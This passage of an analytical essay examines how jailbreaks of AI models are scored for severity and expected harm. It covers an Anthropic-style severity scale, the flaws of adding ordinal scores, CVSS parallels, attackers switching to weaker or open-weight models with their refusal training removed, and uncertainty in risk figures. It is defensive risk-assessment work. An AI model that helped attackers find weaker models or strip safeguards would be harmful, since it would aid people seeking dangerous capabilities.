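| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools he already has | 4 if the output is as good as a specialist's or greatly speeds up specialists |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
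| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public |

The scores add up to one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

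Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result or if no fix is likely soon.

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A hypothetical jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have scored as severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Since a CJS score depends on what other tools can do at the time, it needs a date and a list of the tools that the assessors compared the model with.

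By the same reasoning, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of the other models were right, which is sensible for a technique that gives attackers nothing new. But the company whose product was withdrawn helped write a scale on which the withdrawal looks unjustified, so someone else should probably have the final say over the scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a similar point about ownership and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, which publishes security guidance.

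### Can the four scores be added?

The scores are ordinal, which means that a 3 is worse than a 2 but not by any stated amount. Adding them treats every step as equal. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, and compare two jailbreaks:

| | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum | Sum if 0–4 become 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 30 |
| Jailbreak B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 20 |

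Jailbreak A gives specialists a powerful new ability but is hard to find and use. Jailbreak B helps almost anybody slightly. B is worse on the original numbers and A is worse on the new ones, so the ranking depends on the choice of numbers, even though both sets keep the scores on each axis in the same order.

Adding the scores is defensible if they are logarithms, so that each extra point multiplies the harm by a fixed amount. Adding them is then the same as multiplying the factors, as the formula for expected harm does. Anthropic may have this in mind, since it calls its levels "logarithmic in spirit".

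The defence works only if a point multiplies harm by the same factor on every axis, and there is little reason to expect that. In the example of a thousand attempts, leaking a jailbreak multiplied the harm by 2.4. With 90,000 novice attempts instead of 900, the same leak would multiply it by 39. The effect of a point of discoverability depends on how many people are waiting to use the jailbreak. No axis covers that number or the chance that the provider catches them.

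The floor rule makes errors in the sum harder to correct. Reviewers can raise A's level if they think its total is too low, but they can't lower B's if they think its total is too high. Some bias towards caution is reasonable in a safety scale, but too many high ratings would make them less useful for deciding what to fix first. Publishing the four scores beside the level would take no extra work and would let readers see whether a high rating comes from a dangerous ability or just from a well-known trick.

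Software security has already had this problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, rates flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations used those ratings to decide what to repair, though the ratings don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. A jailbreak technique could likewise get the same score whether it is used on a customer-service bot or on an agent that controls a company's servers.

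Several scales for jailbreak severity now exist. 0DIN, which pays for reports of jailbreaks, describes a score from 0 to 10 in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale would let a company and a government debate the same number, but it would measure severity rather than expected harm.

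### If attackers use another model

Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who fail to jailbreak one model could "shop around" for another. Some models are enough easier to jailbreak than others to make this worthwhile, and anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusal training. Strong safeguards on one model may therefore only move the harm to other models.

The usual approach is to count the risk a model adds beyond the available alternatives. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack without AI, 6% with an open-weight model, and 10% with a jailbroken leading model. If the leading model's safeguards hold, he can still use the open-weight model, so his chance is 6%. The safeguards therefore reduce the risk by 4 percentage points, which is less than the 9-point difference between the jailbroken model and no AI, but well above zero.

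The size of that gap depends on how far the alternatives lag behind. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark, so an attacker may gain more by breaking the better model than by using a weaker one. If open models catch up in about eight months, as CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests, safeguards on a closed model delay public access to a new ability by about that long. That may be enough time to repair a lot of vulnerable software, but it is less useful against a danger that nobody knows how to fix.

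Developers already reason this way about their own releases. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described training the company's open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing it with models already available. The modified model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high biological risk.

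When each company measures only the risk its own model adds, they can all miss the risk their models add together. Suppose two leading models are equally capable and equally easy to jailbreak, each gives our attacker a 10% chance of success, and there is no open-weight alternative. Withdrawing one model would not reduce his chance, because he would use the other, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk. Withdrawing both would reduce his chance to 1%, so together the models add 9 percentage points. A regulator should therefore also estimate the added risk of all the models combined.

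The safety case by Clymer and colleagues describes its baseline in one place as a world where this chatbot is not offered, and in another as a world with no AI assistants. These baselines differ if rival assistants exist, so a developer could choose the one that makes its product look safer.

FAR.AI draws a different lesson from attackers switching models. The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, which is an argument for strengthening the weakest models, not for giving up on the strongest. That could work for closed models, but it is much harder for models whose weights people have already downloaded. A public ranking also saves attackers from having to find the weakest model themselves.

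### When nobody knows who the attackers are

The number of experts in the example was invented, and a real developer might not have a much better estimate. Suppose there could be between one and 100 expert attempts a year, and each success could do between 10 and 250 units of harm. The total harm would then be between 107 and about 20,000 units, so publishing the single figure 499 would suggest more precision than anyone has.

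Multiplying uncertain factors compounds the uncertainty. If four inputs could each be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81. Critics are right that a single risk figure built from such inputs can mislead, especially when someone copies it into a summary without its assumptions.

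A developer can sometimes make a decision even when the range is wide. Suppose it can deploy only one of two filters. The first halves the experts' success rate, which prevents 20 units of harm per expert attempt. The second stops novices completely, which prevents 9 units a year. The first filter is better if experts make at least one attempt every two years or so. If the alternative were instead a filter that stopped all practised users, preventing 90 units a year, the break-even point would be 4.5 expert attempts a year. That lies inside the range, so the developer would have a good reason to study its account records before choosing.

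Scenarios avoid some of the guesswork because they don't require a probability estimate. A developer can describe what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, if an open model became as capable as its own, or if a well-funded group started trying to break the safeguards. Each scenario still needs assumptions about the attackers, but readers can replace those assumptions with their own. But the developer picks the scenarios and may leave out the worst ones.

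The complete failure that Clymer and colleagues simulate leaves less room to pick a favourable scenario, because it replaces the safeguarded chatbot with the unguarded one. In the invented case, expected successes would rise towards 4.1 a year, however well the red team thought the safeguards worked. If a developer could accept that number, it wouldn't need the safeguards. Otherwise, it would have to show that it can notice the failure and restrict access before many of those attackers finish.
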